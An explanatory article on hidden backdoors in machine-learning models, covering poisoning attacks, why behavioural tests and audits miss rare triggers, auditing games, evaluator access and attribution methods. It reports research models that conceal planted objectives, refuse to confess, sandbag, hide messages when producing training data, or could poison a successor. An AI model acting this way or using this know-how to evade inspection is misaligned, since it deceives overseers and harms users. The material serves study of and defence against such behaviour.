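# Hidden backdoors in machine-learning models: how they undermine interpretability and robustness, and why they matter for AI safety

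## What a backdoor in a machine-learning model is

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret feature, called the trigger. Few inputs contain the trigger, so the model almost always acts normally. A trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a phrase in a prompt or a pattern of digits in a form. Some writers call backdoors trojans. Computer-security researchers have studied backdoors in neural networks since 2017. Backdoors also matter for AI safety, because much of the evidence that a model is safe comes from observing it on inputs that somebody thought to try, which may not include the trigger.

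Ordinary software can have backdoors too, but there the hidden rule is a piece of code, which a person or a scanner can in principle find by reading it. A machine-learning model's behaviour comes instead from its weights, a large table of numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs fit the training examples. In a plain-language account of its research on detection, Microsoft likewise distinguishes malicious code packed into a model file from hidden behaviour in a poisoned model's weights. Malware scanners are the first defence against the malicious code, but they can't detect behaviour hidden in the weights.

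### The loan classifier

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company, called Snoogle, to train a classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into categories. The classifier uses a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount to approve or refuse a loan. Snoogle builds it so that a tiny change to any application, for instance in the last digits of the amount, guarantees approval. Snoogle can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service to people the bank would have turned down. The bank tests the classifier on data Snoogle has not seen and finds that its accuracy is good. The test doesn't reveal the backdoor because none of the applications in that data have been altered in this way.

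Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper on finding backdoors in language models, write the definition as a conditional policy. Let x be the input, y the output, T the trigger, and p(y | x) the probability that the model gives output y on input x. Then:

- p(y | x) = pᵗ(y | x) if x contains T
- p(y | x) = pᵇ(y | x) if it does not

Here pᵇ is the baseline behaviour and pᵗ is the target behaviour. For the bank, pᵇ is the ordinary lending decision and pᵗ is approval regardless of the customer's income. The target behaviour can produce different outputs for different prompts. For example, some of the language models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested wrote different code for each prompt, but with security holes whenever the trigger was present. Researchers use the term "sleeper agent" for language models like these, which are deliberately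 trained to behave well until a trigger appears.

Real models follow the formula only approximately. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger can often activate the hidden behaviour too, though how well they work varies from model to model. In the smallest model they tested, a single token (a word or piece of a word) from the trigger activated the behaviour about half the time.

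Two numbers measure how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears. The false trigger rate is the share of clean inputs, those without the trigger, on which it appears anyway. An effective backdoor has an attack success rate close to 1 and a false trigger rate close to 0. If a tester puts the trigger into 100 of 200 applications that a classifier without the backdoor would refuse, and the backdoored classifier approves 97 of the triggered applications and 2 of the others, the attack success rate is 0.97 and the false trigger rate is 0.02. The test uses only applications that should be refused because approvals of creditworthy customers would otherwise count as successes. Many studies report performance on clean inputs instead of the false trigger rate, and *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*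 (2025) treats this performance as no less important than attack success.

Computing the attack success rate requires knowing the trigger. Researchers know it because they planted the backdoor themselves. The bank can measure only accuracy on clean applications, because it doesn't know the trigger.

### Where backdoors come from

The current idea of a backdoor goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Gu and colleagues observed that training a large neural network was so expensive that many users paid someone else to do it, or downloaded a trained model and adapted it. Both practices gave a stranger control over the weights. They considered a customer who accepts a model only if it reaches a target accuracy on private test data, and asked whether a dishonest trainer could meet that target with a model that contains a backdoor.

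In a first experiment with handwritten digits, the researchers' backdoored network misclassified more than 99% of images containing the trigger. Its average error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network without the backdoor. They then backdoored three models that classify US traffic signs in photographs, so that each would label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if it had a small sticker on it (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, depending on the model). The models did so for 90 to 94% of stop signs with stickers. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 87 to 90%, compared with 90% for the model without a backdoor. The researchers also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the backdoored model labelled a photograph of it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

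In the model backdoored with the bomb sticker, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88% to 76%, a drop that the averages don't show. A customer might have noticed it by comparing the model with one without a backdoor, but not by checking only whether overall accuracy met a target.

A dishonest trainer controls the data, the settings and the final weights. Data poisoning requires much less control, because the attacker only corrupts some of the training examples and an honest developer trains the model. Language models are exposed to this attack because they train on text from the public web, which outsiders can alter. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to corrupt a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model.

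Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, and found it wrong. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Into each training set they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. They measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 already meant visibly degraded output, and with 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. 100 documents were not enough to create the backdoor. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The same held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw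 model into an assistant, where a hundredfold increase in clean examples made little difference to the attack success rate.

So a larger training set does not dilute the poison, though many had supposed it would. Souly and colleagues do not claim that a few hundred web pages could compromise a finished product. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that developers normally apply before release, and further training on clean text slowly weakened one of them. Producing gibberish is also simple to learn, so a backdoor that makes a model take harmful actions in a particular context might need more examples.

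An attacker can also plant a backdoor without training, by making small direct edits to a finished model's weights. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a demonstration of this method, which Microsoft had not seen attackers use. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes the risk to the supply chain of coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs for a user. It warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, meaning that an outsider's commands run on the user's machine. The harm can be much greater than with Snoogle's classifier, which can at worst approve a bad loan, because an agent can do whatever its permissions allow.

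Most of this evidence comes from researchers who attacked their own models, so it shows which attacks are possible but gives little indication of how often they happen.

### Adversarial examples, spurious correlations and jailbreaks

Models misbehave on particular inputs for other reasons too, and the boundaries are less tidy than the definition suggests.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. Gu and colleagues called such inputs "bugs in non-malicious models". The attacker searches for a weakness that is present even after honest training, whereas a backdoor attacker picks the trigger first and makes the model respond to it. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a cleaned loan application can also count as an adversarial example, because it differs only slightly from one that the classifier rightly refused, and the classifier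 now approves it. Telling a backdoored input from an ordinary adversarial example requires knowing whether an honestly trained classifier would make the same mistake, which the application alone cannot show.

In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied language backdoors whose trigger is a writing style or a sentence structure instead of a fixed word. They found that the backdoor was not the main cause of the very high success rates published for these attacks. They therefore proposed measuring the attack success rate on a clean model too, and reporting the difference. If restyled sentences caused errors in a poisoned model 95% of the time and in a clean one 70% of the time, the backdoor would account for only 25 percentage points.

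A spurious correlation is a pattern that happened to hold in the training data and that the model relies on, although it has no bearing on the right answer. Suppose that one branch of the bank had unusually reliable customers and also rounded every loan to the nearest thousand. A classifier trained on its records might learn to favour round numbers. Round numbers are common, so the bank would probably find the resulting mistakes in its own tests. A backdoor's trigger, by contrast, is normally rare, and someone chose it deliberately.

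A rare pattern that nobody on the developer's side chose is harder to classify. Bullwinkel and colleagues list a well-meaning user who includes poisoned data by mistake as one source of backdoors, and Microsoft adds that "benign failures" in building a model could also produce backdoor-like behaviour. The conditional formula covers both cases, since it requires a trigger and two behaviours but no attacker. It would also cover deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training because it reasons that this serves a different goal later. The wide definition is sensible for someone inspecting a model, because a dormant behaviour that arose by accident is no easier to find and no less harmful than one planted on purpose.

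Jailbreaks are prompts that get a language model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse, and they work on models that nobody has tampered with. A backdoor can produce behaviour that looks the same. In one fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger followed them. A single exchange would look like a jailbreak, with a harmful request, some odd words and a compliant answer. Strings similar to the trigger usually left the model's normal behaviour intact, a result Souly and colleagues reported as high near-trigger accuracy, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often worked, so this precision is not a dependable sign of a backdoor. A better test is to try the same words on a copy of the model trained without poisoned data.

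An honestly trained copy of the classifier would also do much to settle the other disputes, but the bank does not have one. It hired Snoogle because it could not train a classifier itself.

### What an inspector can see and try

Without an honest copy, a great deal depends on what the inspector can see. With black-box access, the inspector can only send inputs and read outputs, as when the bank submits applications to a server that Snoogle runs. With white-box access, the inspector also sees the model's architecture and weights. Security papers often use these terms for what the attacker can see. Goldwasser and colleagues use them for the inspector, and that is the sense that matters for detection. (They also prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors escape efficient inspection of either kind.)

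The available tools depend on this distinction. Microsoft's scanner for language models, for example, needs the model files, so customers who can reach a proprietary model only through an online interface cannot use it. Even full access to the weights does not reveal their history. According to Pogorelec, AI agents that Microsoft asked to audit edited models could spot suspicious changes, but reliable detection required comparing the models with the original weights. A company can use such a comparison to check whether someone altered a model on its way from the developer, but this would not help the bank, because its original came from Snoogle.

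The table lists the main checks. Most are static, meaning the inspector judges the model before anyone uses it, though some can also run during use to test whether an incoming input is a trigger. The standard in the last column is high because failing to find a trigger is much weaker evidence than ruling one out. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, said that no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt.

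| Check | What the inspector does | What it would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Runs the model on chosen inputs and looks for bad outputs. | The test inputs cover every trigger that could matter. |
| Explanations of single predictions | Uses an attribution method, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to one output. | The scores track what really drives the output, on triggered inputs as well as clean ones. |
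| Trigger reconstruction | Searches for an unknown trigger by using the suspect model itself. | The search would have succeeded if any trigger existed, whatever its form. |
| Activation analysis | Examines the model's internal activations, often with a probe, a simple classifier trained on them. | Every hidden behaviour leaves a trace there that the analysis can pick up. |
| Robustness tests and certificates | Alters inputs and watches for changed outputs, or seeks a mathematical guarantee that no change below a stated size alters the output. | The result holds for the inputs the model will meet in use, and for changes as large as any trigger. |
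| Further training | Trains the model again on clean data or safe behaviour, to erase whatever is hidden. | The behaviour has gone, including on triggers that the inspector never tried. |

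## Why behavioural tests and audits miss a dormant trigger

A behavioural test can expose a backdoor only if an input contains the trigger or something close enough to activate it, which is why the bank's accuracy test missed Snoogle's backdoor. The amount of testing needed depends mainly on how often the trigger appears.

### The arithmetic of spot checks

Let p be the probability that any one test input contains the trigger, and suppose that the tests are independent of each other. One test misses the trigger with probability 1 − p, and n tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So the chance that the trigger appears at least once is:

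1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one ordinary application in a million happens to end in the trigger digits, a test on 10,000 applications has about a 1% chance of including such an application. For a 95% chance, the bank would need to test about three million applications, which a big lender might have on file.

Triggers for language models can be so rare that random testing is very unlikely to find them. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, three-token sequences. If an attacker picked one at random, a tester who tried a billion sequences would have a 1 in 125,000 chance of hitting it. Trying every sequence at a thousand per second would take almost 4,000 years. Long inputs improve the odds, since a random text of 1,000 tokens contains 998 overlapping three-token sequences, but a tester who tried a billion such texts would still have less than a 1% chance of finding the trigger.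 The search would be shorter if approximate versions of the trigger also worked, but each additional token in the trigger would make it 50,000 times longer.

Attackers have a reason to prefer an odd trigger, because testers and users are both more likely to enter an ordinary phrase by chance.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that testers discover the backdoor whenever the trigger appears. The hidden behaviour must also occur, and somebody must notice it. If a is the attack success rate and d is the chance that the tester recognises the bad output, p in the formula becomes p × a × d. A security hole in a page of working code is much easier to overlook than a loan approval for an applicant the bank knows has no money. If testers catch one such hole in ten, they need about ten times as many tests.

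Suppose the bank runs n tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were q, this would happen with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. The bank can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. After 30,000 clean tests, this upper limit is one in 10,000.

The bound is correct, but it applies to the average over inputs like those tested and doesn't limit how the model treats the worst input. Snoogle's clients all bring the trigger, so if 500 apply, roughly 500 get loans. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) observe in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without additional assumptions. The 3/n bound assumes that future inputs will resemble the tested ones, and anyone who has the trigger can violate that assumption at will.

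### Triggers that tests cannot contain

For some triggers, p is zero until the model is in use, so running more tests beforehand doesn't help. The simplest example is a future date. A tester can find a backdoor that reacts to a written date by typing that date into a prompt, but only if they think of trying it. Real events are harder to imitate. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) describes language models trained to switch on a hidden behaviour when they read news headlines from after their training data ended. Testers don't have next year's headlines, and although invented ones might set off the behaviour, a tester would have to suspect this kind of trigger to write them.

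Signs of real deployment can also be a trigger, and they are hard to reproduce in a test. An agent working inside a company sees years of old email, colleagues who reply and payments that go through. Testers can imitate some of this, although some models can detect that they are being tested. Other parts are unsafe to reproduce, because a backdoor that fires during a test with real payments can do real damage.

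### Audits of models with planted secrets

Auditors follow hunches, investigate odd outputs and adjust their approach as they learn, so they may be more likely to find a trigger than the calculation for random inputs suggests. Researchers measure how well auditors do by planting a secret in a model and asking them to find it without telling them what it is.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known of these auditing games in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a language model to do whatever it predicted reward models (the automated graders used in training) would score highly, even when users would not want it. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the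 objective, using behavioural attacks, searches of the training data and analysis of the model's activations. The fourth team could only send queries and did not find it.

The result is often used to argue for giving auditors more access, and it does support that. But four teams are a small sample, and the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so the game can't show which mattered more. *Auditing games for sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game in which the planted secret was a tendency to underperform deliberately on tests of ability. Black-box access was again not enough to identify the altered models.

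Auditing games with human teams are slow, and nobody can replay one after learning the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 models to investigate, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Half of the models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers had then trained all of them not to confess, some more strongly than others. In each run, the auditor questioned a model at length and submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model with each set of tools.

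With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58% by using another language model to write many varied text fragments, which the suspect model then continued without the usual chat format. White-box tools, which read or alter activations, were less useful. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had only the lighter training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they did slightly worse than chat alone. No tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

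These results may not fully carry over to backdoors, because most of the planted behaviours had no secret trigger. The objective in the game that Marks and colleagues ran affected many everyday requests, such as recipes. In AuditBench, one model always flattered the user, and others promoted themselves or tried to form an emotional bond in normal conversation. The auditor reliably found these behaviours by chatting. Several others depended on a subject or a task. One model withheld information when users might harm animals, and the auditor found this by chat in 60 of 64 runs. Another expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. In one version of that model, the auditor found the behaviour by chat in only 1 of 16 runs.

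Only two of the 14 behaviours come close to a backdoor, because they depended on what the model believed about its situation. One model hid messages about AI welfare in its outputs when it thought it was producing training data for other models. The other gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely discovered this favouritism by chatting, and none of the white-box tools helped. Making the model write the user's side of the conversation worked better. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the auditor followed this clue to identify the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

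That result is encouraging because the model revealed its own trigger. But a person could also have guessed that trigger, and the auditor could test it as soon as the idea came up. An auditor could not guess a random string of tokens this way, so AuditBench's success rates probably overstate how well auditors would do against deliberately planted backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than ones where a bad behaviour emerged more diffusely.

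The auditor also had an advantage over real inspectors because it knew that every model was hiding something. The set included no honest models, so the success rate does not measure how often an auditor would falsely accuse one. But the auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, is much weaker than the strongest models available in late 2026, and a better one would waste fewer clues. In one case, a white-box tool had picked up features related to programming contests in a model that cheated on coding tests, and the auditor responded with generic questions about puzzles.

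### Asking the model

An inspector could also ask the model about its own behaviour. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to behave in a particular way, such as taking risky gambles, only when a trigger was present. They then asked the models, without the trigger, whether their behaviour depended in an unusual way on some feature of the input. Although nothing in their training had described the backdoor, the backdoored models were more likely to answer yes than models trained on similar examples in which the trigger and the behaviour were unconnected.

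By default, however, the models could not state their triggers. Betley and colleagues connect this with the "reversal curse", the tendency of a language model that has learned to go from A to B to fail at going from B to A. Backdoor training teaches a model to go from the trigger to the behaviour, but an inspector asks it to go from the behaviour to the trigger. When the researchers added reversed examples to the training data, some models could name their triggers.

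Models therefore have some knowledge of their own backdoors, but the evidence for this is a difference between backdoored models and controls. An inspector with a single suspect model and no control would struggle to interpret a "yes". A "no" is also hard to interpret, because a model can be trained not to confess. The AuditBench models often confessed readily at first, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to, and after that they rarely did. When the researchers altered activations to try to make the models more honest, the models often admitted to faults they did not have. The auditor followed these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. Asking a model about backdoors takes little effort and may catch one that arose by accident, but it is a poor defence against an attacker who expected the question.

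### The argument over access

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than query access to a model, and backdoors are among their examples of why. A model has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors choose the ones they think are relevant. Such searches have proved unreliable for finding failures that standard test sets miss. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

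With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change the output, to search for harmful inputs much more efficiently than by trial and error. The auditor can also alter the model's internal activations directly until it misbehaves. Casper and colleagues suggest that this may expose backdoors that are hard to reach through inputs, though they describe such methods as an active area of research. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to the training data, code, documentation and internal test results. The training data is particularly important here because it contains the evidence of any data poisoning.

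Companies have reasons to refuse auditors access to a model's internals. Weights and trade secrets could leak, and people could misuse a leaked model. Casper and colleagues add that a thorough audit might reveal weak performance, vulnerabilities or careless risk management, which could damage a company's reputation and perhaps make it legally liable.

Casper and colleagues think safeguards can handle the risk of leaks from white-box audits. A developer could let auditors run white-box tools through a restricted interface, without giving them a copy of the weights. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock version of the model, and the developer could then run those tests on the real one. Or auditors could work on site, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear facilities, under confidentiality agreements like those that bind financial auditors. Casper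 and colleagues point out that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another. They concede that nobody has yet designed an interface that is both secure and flexible enough for a full audit.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access, treating it as the necessary minimum for an informative audit. Such access carries fewer risks than stronger access, works for any kind of model, and produces results that reflect how the system would behave in practice. This last point is an advantage over white-box evidence, which somebody has to interpret. If the model has a backdoor, though, the results reflect its behaviour only on the inputs the auditor sent. If the trigger is a sign of real deployment, they may not reflect even that, because the model could answer the same request differently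 in use.

The best tools in AuditBench were black-box, which complicates the case for white-box access. But those tools let the auditor write part of the model's reply or prompt it without the chat format, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. Because "black-box" covers different levels of access, a company that offers it should specify which level.

### What assessors can now see

When Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024, the known outside audits of leading models had been black-box, with limited documentation. Access has since widened. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, the unedited text in which a model reasons before it answers. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with similar access, under a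 confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published account.

By September some evaluators were asking for earlier and broader access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late, because the company may already have been using it internally for a long time. The article mentions a misaligned model that tries to poison its successor, which could create a backdoor without an outside attacker. Apollo proposes embedding evaluators inside the company with the same level of access as an employee.

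Anthropic and OpenAI have both arranged to embed outside evaluators, on different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with a defined task. Goodfire, for example, will analyse model internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the arrangements in detail.

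| Assessor | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol through an online interface, with raw chains of thought | OpenAI had to review and approve the post |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | "Employee-like" access for a team of six | No veto, but Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people for four months, with selected models, training checkpoints, relevant training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
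| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks with a handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected internal tests and many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI fell short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Such disputes are hard to settle because, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges, there is no agreed standard yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

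Training data and earlier checkpoints are the most valuable items in the table for finding a backdoor. An auditor can search the data for poisoned examples, although the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used were a tiny fraction of the training text. An auditor can also compare checkpoints from before and after a suspicious stage of training. Raw chains of thought are probably less useful, because the trigger is unlikely to appear in them when the input is clean. The assessments at OpenAI mostly concern misaligned behaviour, and the tests and monitors meant to catch it, rather than planted triggers.

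People outside the company see much less than the assessors do, and a report that auditors found no backdoor is only as informative as its account of what they examined and tried. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers a different subject, gives METR's main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

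The chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report. The company declined in its reply of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), saying that the missing material could speed up other developers. It accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The chair answered the same day that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the evidence, but does not rule out showing it to the committee in confidence (Byrne, 2026).

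## What explanations of single predictions show when a model is backdoored

An inspector can use an attribution method to estimate which parts of an input led to a particular output. For images, the result is usually a saliency map, which highlights the most important pixels. These explanations could expose a backdoor that accuracy tests miss. For example, if an explanation showed that a classifier approved a loan because of the last two digits of the amount, a loan officer would know something was wrong.

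### How attribution methods work

Let f(x) be the model's score for one output, such as approval, on an input x with parts x₁ to xₙ. Gradient methods calculate ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score changes as part i changes, and this requires white-box access. A plain gradient can mislead when a feature has already had its full effect. If an extra dollar no longer helps a very rich applicant, the gradient for income is close to zero, even though income decided the case. A method called integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a reference input x′, such as a black image, to the real input x:

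(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Another gradient method, Grad-CAM, looks at a late layer of an image network and produces a coarser map.

Occlusion and ablation need only black-box access. They replace part of the input with a neutral value, run the model again and record how much the score drops. Occlusion slides a blank window across an image, while ablation removes groups of pixels that the user chose in advance.

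LIME also works from outputs alone. It makes many copies of the input with different parts removed, and fits a simple linear model to the results:

f(z) ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if a copy keeps part i and 0 if it doesn't, and the weight wᵢ is that part's score. The linear model only has to match the real model near this input.

### Why clean inputs give nothing away

Suppose Snoogle's loan classifier calculates f(x) = g(x) + B × t(x), where g is the ordinary lending score, t(x) is 1 if the amount ends in the trigger digits and 0 otherwise, and B is a bonus large enough to guarantee approval. For a clean application, t(x) is 0 and stays 0 under a tiny change to the input, so it adds nothing to the gradient. Blanking out the income or the address doesn't create the trigger digits either, so occlusion gives the same scores as it would for g alone. The same is true of LIME, unless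 one of its altered copies happens to contain the trigger. The resulting explanation is correct, and it leaves out the backdoor because the backdoor played no part in this decision.

Unlike such a tidy sum, a real network may treat clean inputs slightly differently after learning a hidden rule. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether such changes could help an inspector. They studied spurious correlations instead of planted backdoors, but in a very similar set-up. In one task, they trained a network to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, with a hospital tag on every image from one age group. The network learned to rely on the tag. They then compared its saliency maps for untagged images with those from a normal network, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

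Three of the four attribution methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, and the fourth scored 0.75. So the two networks' maps differed, in some cases a lot, but a map of an untagged image can't highlight the tag. The methods also raised false alarms. When the researchers compared each map of a tagged image with an ideal one that marked only the tag, similarity was 0.65 to 0.81 for the network that relied on the tag, and still 0.46 to 0.61 for the one that ignored it.

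Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. When the classifier relied on a spurious signal, people who had not been warned about such signals gave it a median rating of 4 out of 5 if they saw no explanations and 3 if they saw any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model. Among people who had been warned, the median was below 3 only for those who used a method that measures how much the model relies on a concept the user names.

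*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some methods may detect unknown spurious correlations. It evaluates them by comparing explanations from models with and without the spurious signal. The comparison shows that the explanations contain some information, but an inspector who has only the suspect model can't make that comparison.

### When the inspector has a triggered input

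The inspector's task is much easier with a triggered input, for example if the bank investigates a loan it should never have approved. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, used this situation to grade attribution methods, since a researcher who planted the trigger knows which pixels caused the mistake. They built 36 backdoored image classifiers from three standard architectures. Half had a single grey square as the trigger, and the other half had eight triggers, each leading to a different label. The researchers applied seven attribution methods to triggered images and drew a box around the region each method highlighted.

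They measured success mainly by intersection over union and recovering rate. Intersection over union is the area that the box shares with the trigger, divided by the total area the two cover. If a 60×60 box lies 20 pixels to one side of a 60×60 trigger, they share 2,400 of 4,800 pixels and the score is 0.5. The recovering rate is the percentage of images that the model classifies correctly after the researchers restore the original pixels inside the box.

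The table gives the results for one architecture, VGG16, with a square trigger in the bottom right corner. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the plain gradient, and guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM.

| Method | Overlap, 20×20 trigger | Overlap, 60×60 trigger | Recovering rate, 20×20 | Recovering rate, 60×60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.36 |
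| Grad-CAM | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Occlusion | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Feature ablation | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

Every recovering rate was lower for the larger square, although a big trigger might seem easier to find. The plain gradient tended to highlight only the edges of large triggers in this architecture, and the pixels left behind could still cause the mistake. Other architectures gave different results. On ResNet-50, guided Grad-CAM reached an overlap of 0.80 and a recovering rate of 0.98 for a 40×40 trigger in the corner. Occlusion had the best overlap for the large corner trigger on VGG16, at 0.54, but this fell to 0.10 when the trigger could appear anywhere. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to the fixed steps in which the occlusion window moves.

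The conclusion that LIME alone can uncover the entire trigger is too strong. LIME did have the best recovering rate on 14 of the 18 models with eight triggers. But where those triggers differed in shape, its overlap was only 0.13 to 0.18, so its boxes were probably much larger than the triggers. Even a box around the whole picture would have a perfect recovering rate, though it wouldn't show an inspector where the trigger is.

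Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, added a useful baseline: a plain edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without consulting the model at all. They planted patch triggers in two classifiers and ran 16 attribution methods on 100 triggered images, measuring how well each map correlated with the trigger's true position. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Five others, including LIME and the plain gradient, beat it on average, but not by much. A saliency map can therefore look sensible, because it follows the shapes in the picture, while containing little information about the model. (Most of the paper concerns tools that synthesise triggers without needing a triggered image.)

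Occlusion's success is surprising because these patches appeared at random positions, and it had done badly on randomly positioned patches in the 2020 test. The two studies used different models, measures and settings, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that other settings might have improved their results.

### What later benchmarks changed

In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) argue that the 2020 test did not guarantee that the trigger alone changed the prediction, and that comparing regions is too crude to detect small differences between maps. Their benchmark, BackX, uses individual pixels instead of boxes. It restores the highest-scoring pixels to their values in the clean image, a few per cent at a time, and measures how often the backdoor still works. It also measures trigger recall, the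 share of the trigger's pixels that the method scored among the highest.

BackX showed that choices papers often leave unstated can change how an explanation method ranks. One choice is whether to ignore the sign of attribution scores, which can be negative. Gradient methods found triggers better when the researchers ignored it. Another is which model output to explain. Grad-CAM and similar methods did better at explaining the model's final probabilities, while integrated gradients and related methods did better with the raw scores from which the model calculates those probabilities.

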